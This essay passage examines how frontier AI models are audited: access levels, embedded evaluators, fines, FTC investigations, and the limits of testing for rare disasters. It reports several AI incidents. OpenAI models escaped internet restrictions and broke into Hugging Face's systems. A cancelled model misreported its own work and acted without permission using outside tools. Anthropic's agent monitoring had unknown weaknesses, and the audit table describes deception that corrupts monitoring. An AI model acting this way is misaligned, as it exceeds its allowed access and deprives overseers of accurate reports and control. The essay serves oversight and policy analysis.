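Anyone can pay to use most leading AI models, which makes them easier to obtain than a diesel car. But terms of service usually forbid trying to get round a model's safeguards, which safety testers have to do. A developer that sees someone repeatedly asking for help with a weapon may reasonably close the account. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours to protect researchers who test in good faith and follow accepted practice.

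A customer also sees only the model's answers, which is called black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains the limits of this access. A tester can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, and can't retrain the model slightly to check for dangerous abilities it normally doesn't show. Some failures are also so unusual that a tester is unlikely to ask the question that triggers them. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

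White-box access lets a tester examine and alter a model's internal workings. Developers fear that outsiders would leak or steal the weights, but Casper and colleagues describe arrangements that let testers run any procedure on a model without being able to copy it. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users.

Outsiders can't test a model if the developer uses it only internally. Unlike a prototype car that never leaves the factory grounds, such a model can still cause harm outside the company. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI models got past restrictions on internet access during an internal test this year and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical work and parts of their own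 research, so some of the most serious risks may come before there is a product to buy.

### The version people use

To change cars already on the road, a carmaker has to recall them or send out an update, as Volkswagen did when it improved its defeat device. An AI developer can change a model for every customer overnight. It can also keep the same model and change what surrounds it, such as the written instructions, the filters, the tools it may use or the rules that decide which of several models answers a question. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

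If a developer changed its settings once a week, and each change had a 5% chance of overturning a finding, the finding would have a 60% chance of still being true after ten weeks. The real figures are unknown because developers often update their systems without letting outsiders retest them.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding include the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when they change. Auditors could also take a statistical fingerprint of the model they tested and compare it with the one on sale. This comparison would have detected Meta's switch between two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, but it would miss a change to a filter. Being able to change a product quickly also has an advantage, because a developer can fix a fault for everyone within hours of hearing about it.

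### Who sets the limit

European law, not the manufacturer, sets the limit on a diesel car's NOx emissions. Yu and colleagues note that standards in other kinds of engineering set a maximum probability of dangerous failure that designers must stay below. No government has set a comparable limit for an AI model's dangerous abilities or behaviour, so developers judge their models by frameworks they wrote themselves.

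The frameworks also leave room for judgement about who does the testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes Anthropic's promise to have evaluations done internally and by outsiders "as appropriate", and OpenAI's promise to work with third parties "when available and feasible".

Legislators can't easily set a limit for a quantity that nobody knows how to measure. A law could require models to refuse 99% of dangerous requests, but the result would depend on which requests were tested, how many attempts were allowed and who judged whether the model had refused. A developer could meet the requirement by testing requests that are easy to refuse. A limit is more plausible for abilities with a clear outcome, such as breaking into a standard network.

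A limit set by outsiders can also be wrong. European regulators set a figure for the share of driving that plug-in hybrids do on electricity, but it was far too high and they are now struggling to correct it. Thresholds for AI would probably need revising much more often.

### Assessors with a key to the building

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance give an idea of how much access an auditor would need to be confident of different things.

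| Level | Length | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safeguards on and off, and some private documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and differences between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and interviews | Secret training runs and long-running concealment |
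| 3, high | Several years | Everything, including the authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the second level, auditors would repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. This is the lowest level at which auditors could expect to catch a developer that reports only its best results. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level could be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They put the third level at early 2027 and the fourth at late 2027, if serious investment began soon, and called both dates uncertain.

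They roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A developer that released five models a year would pay at most $3 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of building them. Second-level audits might cost $1 million or more each, and the higher levels several million a year. Cost is therefore a poor reason not to audit, though a shortage of people is a better one, since only a few hundred work for the specialist organisations.

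Instead of sending documents to outside evaluators, a developer can host them for an embedded assessment. The evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to the developer's systems, staff and records, and usually work in its offices. American law already provides for on-site inspectors at nuclear power plants, banks and meat producers. Embedded evaluators would still be outsiders, whereas Boeing's delegates were company employees who signed on the government's behalf.

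*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two trials of the idea. In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. Finding these with so little effort suggests that there are more. In July and August staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face.

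The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement. The paper recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would control the text of the reports, and the developer could remove sensitive information but not bad news. If the developer failed to deal with a serious problem, the evaluators would take the matter to its board and, eventually, to a government.

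The paper acknowledges developers' worries that evaluators on site will come across trade secrets they weren't looking for, and may find misconduct that leads to lawsuits. Supervision and confidentiality agreements can deal with most of the risk to trade secrets. Finding misconduct is partly the purpose of letting evaluators in, and the risk of lawsuits is why a promise may not hold after a really damaging discovery.

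Stein and colleagues would split this work between private firms and government. Private firms, under public supervision, would do most of the checks of a company's governance and security and most of the tests that need only black-box access. That would free scarce government experts for tests that require access to the model's internals.

### What a false claim costs

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for any developer that counts as large under its law. A developer that lied to release a model a week earlier could gain more than the fine, even if the state were certain to find out. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, but a one-in-ten chance of detection would reduce the expected fine to about one day's revenue.

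The US Federal Trade Commission may be a more serious threat. It can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, including misleading customers. On 14 October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. Investigators can use the documents to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

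*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. A forced redesign could hurt a developer far more than California's fine.

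The commission has not found that either company deceived anyone, and it may never bring a case. Anthropic has told investors that it expects disproportionate scrutiny from the government. Whether or not that is fair, a penalty discourages lying only if companies believe that telling the truth will protect them.

Proof is another obstacle. Prosecutors could show that Volkswagen's cars exceeded a legal limit, but the claim that a model is "safe" is almost impossible to disprove while experts disagree about how to measure safety. A claim that the model refused 99% of the requests in a named test, with specified settings, is much easier to check. Developers that publish precise results therefore take on more legal risk than those that publish vague ones, when it should be the reverse.

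### The case for developers' own tests

Developers' own tests have led them to give up revenue. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

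OpenAI's staff ran the tests, understood the results and stopped the release within weeks of the planned date, without any outsider forcing them to. Boeing's staff had an equally alarming result, a test pilot who took more than ten seconds to react, but the aircraft still went on sale. An outside evaluator that got the model only shortly before its release might have found the same faults, but would have had less time to confirm them and no power to act.

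Developers also create tests that would not otherwise exist, such as OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which uses unpublished experiments. They can test a model during training, when a fault may be easier to correct. They can also test one another's models, as Brundage and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A rival has the skill to find a fault and a motive to look for it, and it was rival tobacco companies that complained about Barclay's filter.

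Rivals are not neutral testers, though. In the antipsychotic trials, each company tested its competitors' drugs against its own and nearly always found its own to be better. Two AI developers that repeatedly test each other's models have the opposite temptation, to be too lenient, because each knows that the other will soon report on its model.

Critics of company-run audits doubt that damaging findings will become public when they matter most. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Facebook suppressed internal warnings about bias and misinformation, as well as Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models, which later became central to its business. The paper adds that internal auditors tend to choose problems that are easy to measure and that matter to customers or regulators. People who are affected by a product but don't use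 it, such as residents of an area where the police rely on an algorithm, may get little attention.

Raji and colleagues also compared audits in finance, health, transport and other fields, and found that every system gave auditors some way to see confidential information. A maker's special knowledge therefore need not prevent outsiders from auditing its product. Their evidence about AI predates today's leading models and comes mostly from areas such as hiring and face recognition. Some of it counts against official testers too. The US standards agency tested face recognition for years but didn't check for differences between ethnic groups until independent researchers published evidence of them.

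OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 is good evidence that developers should run tests of this kind, but it gives no reason for only developers to know the results. OpenAI set the standard that the model failed to meet, and Zeff describes such a cancellation as rare. The delay was also short, since OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale seven weeks later. Nobody outside the company knows how many earlier models had similar results and went on sale anyway.

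### Harms that leave little to learn from

In-use testing suits cars, which burn fuel on every trip, and it can also catch frequent, minor faults in AI models. It helps least with disasters. If a billion conversations pass without one, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a billion, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. However many conversations pass without a disaster, that record can't rule out about three disasters in the same number of future conversations. Even this limit holds only if neither the model nor its users change.

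Aircraft designers have the same problem, and they deal with it by testing parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. AI developers also use several layers of protection, but the layers may not fail independently. Suppose a model wrongly helps with one dangerous request in 100, and a filter misses one in 100. If the failures are unrelated, one request in 10,000 gets through, but if the same disguise works on both, one in 100 does. A developer that tests the layers separately can't tell which rate applies.

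Testers also have to think of a danger before they can design a test for it. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 covered only risks already well understood. Another 33 were designed to find new examples of familiar risks, and just two were designed to find failures nobody had foreseen.

Other industries often tightened their rules only after people had died. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring approval before drugs could be sold after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. A society can learn from a disaster of that size, but it might not recover from the worst disasters that AI developers say their own models could help cause.

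Near misses are the best substitute, because they show how safeguards fail before the damage is large. In October the US government announced that AI companies must report safety incidents immediately. But a report is only useful if someone can find out what went wrong. The outsiders who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.
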